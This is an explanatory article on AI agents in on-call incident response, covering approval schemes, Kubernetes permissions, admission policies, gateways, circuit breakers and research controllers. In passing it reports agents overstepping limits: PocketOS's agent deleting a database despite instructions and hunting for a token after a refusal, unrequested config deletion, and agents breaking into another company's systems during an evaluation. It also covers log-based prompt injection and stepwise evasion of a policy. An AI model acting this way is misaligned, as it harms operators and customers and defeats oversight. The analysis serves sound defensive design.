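Waiting for approval can also do severe damage, because a short overload of the payment service can turn into a retry storm within seconds, and the shop may then need hours to recover. Bala Priya C gives the example of a pod that will run out of memory in 90 seconds, where it may be right to act without asking. But Bala Priya C also warns that teams often cite urgency to give an agent freedom it doesn't need, and recommends asking whether waiting five minutes would make the failure worse. Waiting that long usually doesn't make it worse if payments are slow but working.

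### Should agents act first and call a person later?

*On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) argues that agents should respond first. Companies set their alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, so they ignore weak signs of trouble, such as response times that have crept up by 3%. An agent can investigate these signs at almost no cost. Tane wants companies to run thousands of checks and have agents close the false alarms, fix what they can, and wake an engineer only for a new problem, with the evidence already collected.

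At Anthropic, Claude already monitors alerts about failures in the systems that build and release software and uses written rules to decide whether each can wait until morning, according to the company's *Claude on call*. Palcuie, an Anthropic engineer, doesn't yet trust Claude to run an incident response but hopes agents will take over the obvious rollbacks. Palcuie sees on-call work as a burden on people that exists because systems can't run unattended, and would rather engineers spent the time preventing whole classes of incidents.

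Tane's argument is strongest for investigation. Reading logs changes nothing in the cluster, and the outage formula doesn't count the sleep an engineer loses to a false alarm. The argument is weaker for repairs because it depends on agents recognizing when a problem is beyond them. In benchmark tests, they often kept trying repairs after a wrong diagnosis or kept changing a system they had already fixed. Tane offers no measurements of how well agents perform as first responders, and is building a product for this kind of work.

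Tane's own proposal also keeps people involved in many repairs. An investigation often ends in a code change, with the evidence attached, that an engineer accepts or refuses. Tane suggests giving the agent only read access at first and comparing its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. A company that did this would learn a good deal about the agent's diagnoses before letting it change anything.

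Hochstein (2026) replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein expects agents to handle many incidents successfully, but worries about complex incidents in which agents make the system worse while trying to repair it, and people join only afterwards. Those people then have to understand the original fault, everything the agents changed, and what the agents are still doing. Hochstein can imagine engineers having to fight agents that keep trying to repair the system.

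In the payment example, an agent might restart the pods at 3:12, scale them up to 40 at 3:18 and roll back the release at 3:25. By the time it wakes the engineer at 3:40, the restart has erased the evidence in memory, the extra pods have used up the database connections, and retries have tripled the load. If the engineer then removes some pods, the agent may detect slow payments and add more again. For such cases, Google has what Papapanagiotou and colleagues call a "Red Button", which lets engineers pause every agent's actions at once and block new ones.

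Hochstein is right that the incidents an agent passes to people won't be typical. The agent will have solved the easy cases, so the engineer gets the hardest ones after several failed repairs. Hochstein also argues that better models won't necessarily be easier to predict. His example is OpenAI's agents, which broke into another company's systems during an evaluation in ways no colleague would have considered reasonable.

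His argument is less useful for judging how often this will happen, because it describes a possible incident. Engineers also make outages worse while trying to repair them. Requiring approval would not always prevent such an incident, since an engineer might have approved all three of the payment agent's actions as they came up. But that engineer would at least have known at 3:40 what had changed, and might have stopped after the second repair failed.

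Tane's approach suits frequent, familiar incidents in which a wrong repair does little harm. Hochstein's warning applies to unfamiliar ones, especially after a first repair has failed. An operator can follow both by allowing the agent one small, reversible attempt and requiring it to bring in a person before trying again.

### Will engineers still know how to take over?

People who only approve repairs get less practice at making them. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*. Dissanayake and colleagues summarize the paper as saying that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. If an agent handles every ordinary memory leak, an engineer's first incident in months may be the one Hochstein fears.

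Skill in the task also seems to help people judge an agent's work. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who rated themselves advanced in Python caught 57% of the hidden faults, while beginners caught 17%. The study had only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, so the exact rates are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so practice in supervising agents may not replace practice in the work itself.

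A colleague of Palcuie's who had been on the team for two or three months and had no on-call training used Claude to find the cause of a crash before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs. But Palcuie expects new colleagues to believe Claude when it mistakes a lost cache for a shortage of servers. He warned in the same talk that relying on AI may weaken engineers' skills, according to daily.dev's *Fixing Claude with Claude*.

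Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills artificially when those skills can't keep up with the scale of the work. They want engineers to define safety limits, check the data used to test agents, and govern how the agents behave. Google has up to four times as many software changes to handle, so it can't rely on people typing commands for each incident.

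That argument is convincing for typing commands and searching logs. It is less convincing for diagnosis, because Google's system depends on engineers who can diagnose incidents. AI Operator hands engineers the incidents it can't explain, and the reference answers used to test Google's agents come from repairs that engineers chose or confirmed. If engineers handle fewer incidents, Google will have fewer independent answers to check the agents against, and the engineers who provide them will have had less practice.

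A company could keep some of this skill without giving up the faster repairs. After an agent has handled a routine incident, an engineer could diagnose it from the same evidence before seeing the agent's answer. This would take working hours, but it would give the engineer practice and the company an independent check on the agent.

### Every action, some actions, or a notice afterwards

Operators can reduce the number of approvals needed by setting rules for whole classes of action in advance. Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points* recommends matching an agent's freedom to how reversible an action is, how large its blast radius is, and what regulations apply. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which fixed rules block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides about everything else.

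Fewer approval requests don't guarantee better decisions. In Yan's experiment, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group had to allow or refuse each action as it came up. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four classes of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. That group got 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but its rate of blocking the seven excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower.

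The main reason was that people avoided firm rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were still asked about most of the excessive actions, and they approved 67% of those. The group that reviewed every action approved only 40%. Yan didn't establish why the rates differed. Perhaps people who had written a rule felt they had already dealt with the risk.

These people had no software background and were writing rules for an assistant they had just started using, so an operations team might write better ones. But the team should decide in advance, for as many cases as possible, what the agent may do. For example, it might always allow an agent to delete one payment pod when the other nine can carry the load, and never allow it to delete a Deployment. The rules can't rely on the command name alone, because an agent can use the same command to delete one pod or four. Software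 can also refer a normally allowed action to a person for approval when conditions make it riskier.

Bala Priya C lists actions that should always need approval, whatever the agent's record: changes to a production database, anything that could lose data, changes to security settings, actions that affect more than a set share of capacity at once, and every action during a declared major incident. The last rule is questionable because, although it protects a system that is already fragile, it requires approval even for a small, reversible repair when waiting harms customers most.

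For other actions, Bala Priya C's article suggests giving an agent more freedom once people approve about 95% of its proposals without changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the article has no measurements behind this threshold. Claude Code's users already approve 97% of individual requests, so an agent could reach the threshold because people had stopped reading its proposals. The article also recommends recording how often each type of action turns out to be correct, and a good record there is a much better reason to trust an agent than a high approval rate.

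| Arrangement | When customers wait | What a person can prevent | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Before each action | Any harmful action the person recognizes | Attention drops as requests increase | Few, important changes, or an engineer who is already awake |
| Approve by class | Before actions in the riskier classes | Harmful actions in those classes | A harmful action may fall into an allowed class | A mix of routine and risky repairs |
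| Notice after the fact | Never | Only damage that hasn't happened yet | It is too late for irreversible harm | Small repairs that are easy to undo |

An agent can also act first and notify the engineer afterward. Cloud Native Now's *From PagerDuty to 'Agentic Ops'* describes an agent that rolls back a crashing service, then tells the engineer that the service is restored and what caused the crash. A riskier action, such as clearing a cache, would still need a person's approval first. If the rollback was wrong, the engineer can reverse it after five minutes instead of discovering it the next morning. Notice would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

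Experienced users of Claude Code let the agent continue without approving each step but interrupt it more often than new users do, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. A developer can interrupt the agent while watching it work, but an engineer who is asleep can't, so a notice at 3:12 a.m. needs to wake someone if the service hasn't recovered within a few minutes.

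The team also needs to keep the notices and review them. Only 20% of the developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited what their agents did. Without this record, an on-call team couldn't tell an engineer it had woken what the agent had already tried, or find out later which kinds of repair had gone wrong.

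## What limits can the cluster and its tools enforce by themselves?

A cluster can reject an agent's request because the agent lacks permission or the change is too large. A gateway in front of the cluster can reject it because too many changes have come too quickly. These limits apply regardless of what the agent concludes about the incident. But they can't ensure that a permitted repair is the right one, so an agent that stays within them can still roll back to the wrong release.

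### Instructions and enforced rules

Suppose the shop wants at least eight payment pods running during its sale. It can write this into the agent's instructions, and the agent will usually comply. But the alert, the logs and everything else the model has read also affect what the agent does. It may stop following the instruction during a long investigation, or treat the incident as an exception. An attacker who can plant text in a log may be able to get the agent to break the rule. PocketOS's agent deleted the database despite an instruction against destructive commands.

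An enforced rule is a test in the program that receives the request. If the agent asks for seven pods and the rule allows fewer, the program rejects the request, whatever reasons the agent gives. Shawn Bice, a vice president at AWS, compares this to chess, where the game determines how a piece can move and no prompt can change that, according to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*.

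The program can only enforce rules it can compute. For example, it can compare a requested number with a limit of eight, but it can't apply "don't do anything risky" until someone turns that into numbers, names and lists.

### What Kubernetes permissions can separate

Kubernetes uses role-based access control to limit what each account can do. A role lists kinds of object and the verbs an account may use on them, such as "get" to read an object or "patch" to change part of it. An operator binds the role to the agent's account, which is normally a service account, the type Kubernetes provides for programs. The API server refuses any request that the account's roles don't allow.

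| What the agent should do | Permission it needs | What else that permission allows |
|---|---|---|
| Change the number of copies | Patch `deployments/scale` | Any number, including zero |
| Restart all pods in turn, or roll back | Patch `deployments` | A different release, new memory limits, any number of copies |
| Delete a pod | Delete `pods` | Deleting every pod in the namespace |
| Evict a pod | Create `pods/eviction` | Evicting other pods, as far as disruption budgets allow |

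Permission to scale is easy to grant on its own because Kubernetes has a separate address for the number of copies of a service, `deployments/scale`. An agent with only that permission can add payment pods but can't change the release they run.

Restarting a service writes a timestamp into its Deployment's Pod template, and deploying a new release changes the image name in the same template. Both are patches to the same object, and access control checks only the object and the verb. An agent that is allowed to restart the payment service can therefore also deploy any release to it. The agent could also change the account that the payment pods run under, and so reach data that the agent's own account can't read.

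The retry storm during the sale began when an agent deleted four of the ten payment pods at once. If the agent had only been able to evict pods, and the service had a disruption budget requiring eight available pods, the server would have allowed two evictions and refused the third until a replacement was ready. Eight pods could have carried the load, so this would have prevented the storm. The protection works only if someone writes the budget beforehand.

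A Kubernetes role can add permissions but can't remove those another role grants, so a limited role achieves nothing if the agent also works through an engineer's account, as Kiro reportedly did. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require every agent at Google to have its own identity, separate from any person's, and to receive access only when it needs it. At its December 2026 conference, AWS announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*. With a separate identity, investigators can also see which changes the agent made, and operators can write rules that apply only to the agent.

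### Comparing the old value with the new one

An admission policy can inspect what a patch would change. The operator writes a short expression, and the API server evaluates it before storing the new version of the object. Because the expression can read both the stored version and the proposed one, it can limit the size of a change. This rule refuses to cut copies by more than 20% in one request:

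$$\text{new copies} \ge 0.8 \times \text{current copies}$$

With ten payment pods running, the server would accept a request for eight and refuse a request for one. The policy has to cover both ways of changing the number, the scale address and a patch to the whole Deployment, or the agent can bypass it by accident. It should also apply only to the agent's account, because otherwise it could stop the autoscaler from removing spare pods after the sale.

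A policy can also distinguish a restart from a new release by accepting a patch to the Pod template only if the patch changes just the restart timestamp. For rollbacks, the operator can list the releases that the agent may return to, and the policy can check the requested image against that list. But if the list contains releases 40 and 41, the policy will accept either one, and it can't check which is right for the incident.

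The expression compares only two versions of an object and keeps no record of earlier requests. An agent that keeps removing copies can therefore get much further than 20%:

$$10 \rightarrow 8 \rightarrow 7 \rightarrow 6 \rightarrow 5 \rightarrow 4$$

The policy allows every step until four pods remain, when removing one more would be a 25% cut. The damage starts earlier, at the second request, which leaves seven pods. They can handle 700 requests a second, but customers are sending 750. Deleting pods one by one gets past this kind of policy in the same way.

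A rate limit partly closes this gap by counting requests over time. If the agent can make only one cut every ten minutes, the effects of the first cut have time to show before the second. But the agent could still go from eight pods to seven after ten minutes. Limiting the total reduction works better. If the agent may never go more than 20% below the highest pod count of the past hour, the service keeps at least eight pods for that hour. Another program has to track that highest count, because the admission expression doesn't store past counts.

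A circuit breaker blocks all further changes by the agent once a measurement crosses a threshold, such as two repairs without improvement. A person then has to reset it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want both rate limits and circuit breakers for agents, mainly to end runaway loops, but they don't suggest any thresholds.

The SREGym results give some idea of where to set a breaker. Stratus made about twice as many repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis as after a correct one, so a breaker that trips after two failed attempts would mostly interrupt an agent that has misunderstood the fault. It would also lower the agent's score, because some of those extra attempts worked. On a live service the breaker is probably still worth having, since each failed attempt leaves another change for someone to understand and perhaps reverse.

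### Google's gateway, step by step

The program that checks AI Operator's plans at Google is a gateway called Actus, which also carries them out. Papapanagiotou and colleagues sometimes call the gateway an agent too, but they describe its limits as deterministic, meaning that the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer. A request passes through it like this:

1. Actus offers the agent a catalogue of permitted tools, such as moving traffic away or adding capacity, and filters it to suit the situation.
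2. The agent asks Actus to evaluate an action. Actus fills in the necessary parameters and turns the request into an exact plan.
3. Actus performs a dry run of the plan.
4. It checks that the action targets an open incident.
5. It checks for other actions already in progress.
6. If the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, Actus withdraws the agent's freedom to act alone and asks an engineer for approval.
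7. Actus carries out the plan and keeps checking the systems until it can record whether the mitigation succeeded.

The open-incident check would stop an agent from tidying up something nobody has complained about, as the coding agent did when it deleted an apparent duplicate from a team's configuration. It doesn't prevent a wrong repair during a real incident.

The check for concurrent actions matters because actions that are safe individually can be dangerous together. Suppose the shop runs five clusters, each with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second and a load of 750. If an agent moves all traffic off one cluster, the other four receive about 938 requests a second each and stay within capacity. If a second agent does the same to another cluster at the same moment, the remaining three receive 1,250 each and fail, even though both agents measured enough spare capacity before acting.

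Google's risk assessment includes deployments in progress, the time of day, other active incidents, and how much more downtime the service's objective allows. An active incident is therefore a condition for acting as well as a reason for caution. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the gateway's design, but they don't explain how Google combines these factors into a score. They also don't report how often Actus refused a plan or sent one to an engineer, or how many outages the gateway has prevented.

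As well as the gateway, Google wants safeguards in the underlying tools so that no single tool can take down production, whoever uses it. The tool that drains a location checks available capacity and enforces a global rate limit, whether an agent or an engineer runs it.

As a last resort, engineers can press the gateway's "Red Button" to pause the agents completely. They can instead withdraw every agent's permission to act alone, which still lets the agents investigate and propose repairs. A person has to press the button, so it would have been too slow to save PocketOS's database. In a Kubernetes cluster, a button like this would also leave the controllers running, so if an agent had already set the payment service to one copy, they would shut down the other nine pods unless someone restored the number.

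### What AWS Greenlight can prove

Greenlight, which AWS released as a preview on 1 December 2026, checks agents' actions against rules that customers write in plain language. In *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, Mzekandaba (2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, justified the product by pointing out how small error rates add up. An agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps has just over a one-in-three chance of completing 1,000 steps without one. Rules enforced outside the agent can stop some of these errors from taking effect, though they don't reduce the error rate itself.

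AWS Greenlight translates each rule into mathematical logic. An enforcement engine outside the agent then checks every action against the rules, which the agent can neither see nor change (Lichtenberg, 2026, *A ‘Doctor Strange’ moment for AI?*). Greenlight blocks any tool call that breaks a rule (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). AWS's existing gateway for agents' tools is stricter. According to AWS, once a customer attaches a policy to the gateway, it blocks everything the policy doesn't expressly allow.

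Greenlight's more unusual feature is automated reasoning, which uses logic to examine all the possibilities in a model of a system instead of testing only some of them. Bice again uses chess as an example. There are too many games to play out, but a program can still use logic to check whether any legal move lets the opponent capture the king. Any such move is a counterexample, and if there is none, the program has proved that the rule holds.

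Bice's business examples come from airlines, but the method would also suit the payment service. Suppose at least eight pods must stay up, and the agent has two tools. One reduces the number of pods, but never below eight, and the other deletes a single pod. Each tool looks safe when an engineer tests it. Automated reasoning would find that scaling down to eight and then deleting one pod breaks the rule. The shop could then restrict the second tool to times when at least nine pods are available. According to Millward's *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (2026), Greenlight checks for such combinations of access, as well as for gaps and conflicts between rules.

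The proof covers only the rule as stated and the system as modelled. Bice acknowledges this, and Computertrends adds that a proof doesn't confirm that a company chose the right rules. An agent could obey the eight-pod rule and still raise the payment service to 40 copies, which would use up all the database's connections. No proof about that rule would have revealed that the shop also needed a maximum of 25 copies.

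The model can also leave out something important. If it contains only the agent's tools, it can't account for a machine that fails just after the agent has scaled down to eight pods. And a rule may not capture what its author meant. During a retry storm, all ten payment pods are running but almost no payments go through, so the rule holds while the shop loses sales. AWS notes that the quality of a related product's results depends on how well the customer defines the policy (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, June 2026 announcement).

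AWS's Greenlight can propose rules based on a company's procedures, its security standards and its agents' past behaviour, including rules that nobody has written down. It might well propose the limit of 25 pods if an old incident report mentions the database. It is much less likely to propose a rule for a danger the company has never met or described, and it can't prove that a list of rules is complete.

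AWS has used these techniques for more than a decade, including to verify parts of its access system and its storage service. Those are AWS's own programs, which its engineers can describe exactly, but a customer's cluster during an outage is harder to describe. Greenlight is also only days old, and the companies AWS names, such as Delta Air Lines, are planning to use it, so there are no results yet.

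### ARBITER's four permitted actions

ARBITER, the research controller by Habibi and Leon-Garcia, gives a language model freedom to diagnose but almost none to act. The model receives a summary of the incident and has to answer with one action from a fixed set:

| Action | Limit for each action |
|---|---|
| Add copies | One copy |
| Raise a service's processor allocation | A tenth of a processor core |
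| Evict a pod so that it can move to another machine | One pod |
| Roll back a release | No increase in capacity |

In ARBITER, the model never sends a request to the cluster. A separate program checks that the model's answer has the right format, that the operator allows this action on this target, and that the size is within the limit. Just before carrying out the action, ARBITER also checks the current state of the cluster, including disruption budgets and the number of other repairs in progress. AWS's DNS outage started because a program relied on an out-of-date check.

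If a service has restarted since its last change of release, an ARBITER rollback should still undo the release rather than the restart, because ARBITER looks up the image that was running before that change and requests it by name.

In ten bad-release tests by Habibi and Leon-Garcia, a planner with fixed rules chose a rollback every time. Three Claude models given the summaries from those tests chose the same rollback in all 30 attempts, down to the exact image. In an eleventh case, a pod was slow because another program was using up the processor on the same machine. The fixed rules favoured giving the pod a larger share, which wouldn't have removed the competition, but all three models chose to evict a pod. This suggests that a model can improve on fixed rules even with only four actions to choose from, although the researchers had added the decisive clue to that summary by hand.

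The limits worked as designed. The checking program allowed 77 of 78 recorded model answers and refused one that asked for three extra copies. It also rejected all 11 inputs that the researchers had built to get past it. Some named forbidden actions, such as deleting a whole namespace. Others asked for 99 copies or 50 processor cores, or were malformed or empty.

Those cases are easy for a program that checks names and sizes. But a rollback of a healthy service would also have the right format and a permitted size, and the tests give little evidence about whether anything would stop it. ARBITER requires approval for each plan, but in the experiments the test software, not a person, approved every plan that had passed the checks.

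ARBITER's fixed rules would also have missed the fault in release 42. They link a slowdown to a release only if the release went out within the previous four minutes, but the payment service takes hours to run out of memory.

### AOI's separation of reading and writing

AOI, the system by Yang and colleagues, assigns reading and writing to different agents. The Observer plans the investigation but has no access to the cluster. The Probe can run only read-only commands, such as those that show logs. Only the Executor can change anything, and its commands must match one of 47 approved patterns. A fourth agent summarizes what the Probe and Executor find, and the Observer works from these summaries. Before making a change, the Executor can ask the Probe to check again.

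Yang and colleagues compared AOI with two other agents on the 86 AIOpsLab tasks, using the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, in all three:

| Agent | All 86 tasks | The 13 repair tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AOI | 58.1% | 53.8% |
| Stratus | 43.0% | 23.1% |
| The benchmark's basic agent | 14.7% | 7.7% |

They attribute the gain to separating investigation from repair. An agent that can't do damage while investigating can explore freely, and it has to collect evidence before it changes anything. They report that Stratus sometimes attempted a repair too early and left the system in a worse state.

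That explanation is plausible, but AOI also has its own kind of memory and condenses its evidence, and either could account for part of the difference. A fairer test would give the Observer write access and leave everything else the same. The scores count solved tasks, so they also don't show how many harmful commands the 47 patterns blocked.

Separation doesn't make up for knowledge the model lacks. On seven repair tasks held out from training, AOI with a 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 14.3% of attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 57.1% with the basic agent, which has no such separation.

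Operators can have Kubernetes enforce this design by giving the two agents separate accounts. The Probe, which investigates, would run under a read-only account, and only the Executor would use the account with write access. If a bug in the software then led the Probe to try to delete a pod, the API server would refuse the request.

### When a limit blocks the right repair

Limits that suit normal operation can block or slow an unusual repair. Suppose release 42 starts charging customers twice. The best first step may be to stop taking payments by scaling from ten pods to zero, but the 20% rule forbids that. In the retry storm, the payment service needs at least 23 pods to catch up. An agent that can add only one pod at a time would need 13 actions to get there from ten. At a minute each, the queue would keep growing for 13 minutes.

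A narrow list of actions can also affect which repair the model considers. Habibi and Leon-Garcia discovered this by accident when an early version of their prompt left eviction out of its description of the available actions. The models proposed a different repair for the overloaded machine until the researchers added it.

After a refusal, an agent whose task is to restore payments may look for another way to do it, as PocketOS's agent did when it searched for a token. It is safer for the gateway to send the refused plan and the reason for refusing it to an engineer, who can then carry out the plan, reduce its scope or drop it.

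If a limit applies only to the agent's account, an engineer can get past it by using their own. Google's tools instead apply the same limits to engineers and agents, which protects production from both but could also block an engineer who has good reason to shut down a whole location. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how engineers can stop the agents, but not how they can get past the shared limits.

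When a limit blocks an urgent fix, operations teams usually rely on an emergency override, often called "break-glass" access. An engineer activates an account with wider permissions and gives a reason. The system alerts colleagues, records every command, and withdraws the access after a set time, perhaps an hour. The team then reviews the episode. If engineers repeatedly need the override to get past the same limit, the limit is probably wrong.

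An override must not depend on the system it is meant to fix. Some admission checks run as separate programs that the Kubernetes API server has to call. If such a program crashes, Kubernetes may reject every change the program was supposed to check, including the one that would restart it. An administrator can normally still remove the check, because Kubernetes doesn't apply such checks to changes in the checks' own configuration. But the administrator needs an account that works during the outage, so teams should rehearse removing a check.

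The agent must never be able to use the override. Storing the emergency password in a file that the agent can read gives the agent an extra permission. The engineer should also pause the agent before using the override. If the engineer scales the payment service to zero copies to stop the double charges, the agent may detect only that payments have stopped and start adding copies again, which the 20% rule would not prevent.

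## Can an action's effects be predicted before it runs, or undone afterwards?

An agent can predict some effects and undo others, but the available methods don't cover several of the actions that cause the worst outages. A dry run shows whether Kubernetes would accept a change, and a simulation can estimate which services the change would slow down. Undoing a change restores a cluster's stored configuration well, but it can't clear a queue of retries, recover a failed payment or bring back data that nobody saved.

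### What a dry run checks

In a dry run, the API server processes a request as if it were real but doesn't store the result. Suppose an agent wants to return the payment service to release 41. It adds the dry-run option to its request, and the server checks the agent's permission, merges the change into the current Deployment, applies the admission rules and validates the result. According to Kubernetes, the server then returns either the object it would have stored or an error. If release 41 isn't on the operator's list of permitted releases, the agent can find that out without changing any pods.

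The agent needs the same permissions for a dry run as for the real change. If an operator wants a read-only agent to test rollbacks, the tests have to go through another program that has write access, as Google does with its gateway.

Kubectl also offers a dry run that only prints the object it would send, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for the feature. The object never reaches the server, so this version can't reveal a missing permission or a violated admission rule. The server-side dry run can also reject a change that would really succeed, because the server refuses any dry run that would trigger an admission program with side effects.

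After these checks, controllers don't respond, no pods start, and the server doesn't contact external systems, according to Knative, an add-on for running services on Kubernetes. A rollout to an image that doesn't exist can therefore pass, as can a scale-up to 40 payment pods when the database has connections for only 25.

Plans with several steps are harder to test. Kubernetes can't group changes to different objects into one transaction, so the agent has to test each change separately. The server doesn't store the tested changes, so each test ignores the ones before it. If the agent tests deleting four of ten payment pods, it gets four successful replies, none of which shows that only six pods would remain.

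The cluster may also change between the test and the real request. An agent can guard against this by including the tested object's version number in the real request. If the object has changed since the test, the server rejects the request with a 409 error. This check can't detect a rise in customer traffic, which doesn't change any object.

### GuardedAct's simulated cluster

To estimate what happens after the server accepts a change, an agent needs a model of the running system. GuardedAct, which Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, describe, builds one during the incident:

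1. It collects a diagnosis, a map of which services depend on each other, and recent measurements.
2. A language model proposes a ranked list of repairs. It can choose from restarting, draining, moving traffic, limiting requests and rolling back a configuration.
3. GuardedAct tries each repair on a set of stubs, which are simple programs that stand in for the real services. The stubs replay the last five minutes of measurements, and the simulation follows the effects for 60 simulated seconds.
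4. It carries out a repair automatically if its confidence score is high enough, and otherwise asks a person.

The simulation counts a service as degraded if its slowest 1% of requests take over 50% longer, or if its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. GuardedAct then adds up the damage across all services within three links of the target:

$$B = \sum_{s} w(s) \times p(s)$$

Here $w(s)$ is a service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and $p(s)$ is the share of the simulated minute it spends degraded. Suppose restarting the payment service degrades checkout ($w = 1$) for 30 seconds and order history ($w = 0.4$) for 15 seconds. The blast radius is then $1 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.6$.

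The confidence score combines this with how easily someone could reverse the repair:

$$\text{rollback confidence} = 1 - \frac{B}{B_{\max}} \times (1 - r)$$

$B_{\max}$ is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the incident. The reversibility score $r$ depends only on the type of repair and ranges from 0.90 for a configuration rollback to 0.10 for a restart. Cai and colleagues set these scores from 30 past recoveries. By default, GuardedAct acts alone when the confidence is at least 0.6.

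They tested it on a sample social network with 30 pods, planting five kinds of fault 100 times each:

| Result | Model acts directly | Fixed rules | Model limited to the five repairs | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services degraded afterwards | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Mean time to recovery | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
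| Repairs sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

The simulation added about eight seconds per repair, a short delay given how much it reduced damage. But Cai and colleagues don't describe what the reviewers decided, and an average recovery of 61 seconds leaves little time to wake an engineer. On a real night shift, the 35% of repairs that need a person would take much longer.

Moving the threshold trades automatic repairs for safety:

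| Threshold | Recovered | Harm rate | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 94% | 12% | 5% |
| 0.55 | 90% | Below 4% | 28% |
| 0.70 | 82% | Below 4% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 65% | Below 2% | 80% |

Cai and colleagues recommend a threshold between 0.55 and 0.70. Below that range the agent does more harm, and above it people have to review most of the repairs.

One weakness of the formula is that a configuration rollback always scores at least 0.90, even if it has the largest blast radius on the list, because the formula can subtract at most 0.1. GuardedAct would therefore not refer a configuration rollback to a person at any threshold in this range.

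The confidence score also depends on what else the model proposes. If the payment restart is the only proposal, its confidence is 0.10 and a person has to review it. If the model also proposes a far more harmful repair, with a blast radius of 1.5, the restart's confidence rises to 0.64 and it runs automatically, even though it is as dangerous as before. Comparing each blast radius with a fixed limit would avoid this.

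### When the best action is to wait or ask

GuardedAct assumes that some repair is necessary. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, let the agent also escalate to a person, wait for more evidence, or do nothing. They then look for the policy, a rule for choosing an action in every situation, that solves this problem:

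$$\text{choose } \pi \text{ to maximize } R = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

$$\text{while keeping } C = \mathbb{E}\left[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots\right] \le \epsilon$$

In words, the agent should resolve as many incidents as it can while keeping its average rate of failed or harmful repairs below a limit the operator sets. Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many incidents, and $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost of the agent's action at step $t$. The reward is 1 for resolving the incident, 0 for a partial fix or an escalation, and negative for a failure. The cost records false remediations, which are repairs that failed or made matters worse. The factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight, and $\epsilon$ is the operator's limit.

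A limit on the average would still permit an occasional disastrous repair. Dai and colleagues therefore give each repair three further scores: how far its effects spread, how hard it is to reverse, and how much five prediction models disagree about its outcome. They rule out any repair that exceeds the threshold on even one of these scores, however likely it is to work. For example, restarting a database and clearing a cache might both have a 70% chance of success, but the restart affects far more services and is much harder to reverse.

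In one test, a network fault cut off a payment service. The fixed runbook called for a restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress and affected six other services. The restart scored 0.59 for irreversibility, above the threshold of 0.55, so the new policy rejected it and drained the service's connections instead. The incident was over in 52 seconds. With a threshold of 0.60, the irreversibility check would have allowed the restart.

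Dai and colleagues trained and tested the policy on Train Ticket, a sample booking system with 41 services, using 1,664 planted faults:

| Method | Incidents resolved | False remediation | Escalated to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a risk limit | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Fixed runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Full method with a fixed escalation threshold | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |
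| Full method | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The incidents counted as resolved include those that a person resolved after an escalation. The false remediation rate fell from 18.3% to 11.2%, but if it counts every decision, as the formula suggests, it falls automatically when the agent hands more incidents to people. The agent carried out a repair in at most 63.5% of decisions, so on that reading at least 17.6% of its repairs failed, almost the same share as for the runbook. The method does choose which incidents to hand over better than the other methods do. When Dai and colleagues tuned several methods to escalate about 34% of decisions, theirs had a false remediation rate of 11.4%, and the others had rates of 13.8% to 14.8%.

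Setting a lower operator's limit reduces the measured rate but doesn't guarantee that it stays within the limit. The rate was 7.8% with a limit of 5%, 11.2% with the default limit of 10%, and 16.2% with a limit of 20%, so only the last was within its limit. At the 5% limit, the agent escalated 48.2% of decisions. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally guarantee the limit, because that would require training records that cover every situation the agent will meet, and nobody can verify that. Their records came from a simulated operator.

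The method also escalates less when the on-call engineers are busy, handing over only 2.8% of decisions at a load score of 0.8. This interrupts them less, but they are busiest during a major incident, when an unreviewed mistake may do the most damage.

### Stratus and transactional undo

Stratus, the research system that made repeated repair attempts in SREGym, relies less on prediction. It tries a repair, measures the result and reverses the repair if the system got worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, define how bad a state is with a severity score:

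$$\mu = w_1 \times \text{alerts} + w_2 \times \text{broken service commitments} + w_3 \times \text{unhealthy nodes}$$

If all three weights are 1, a cluster with three alerts, two broken commitments and one unhealthy node has a severity of 6. A complete outage has infinite severity.

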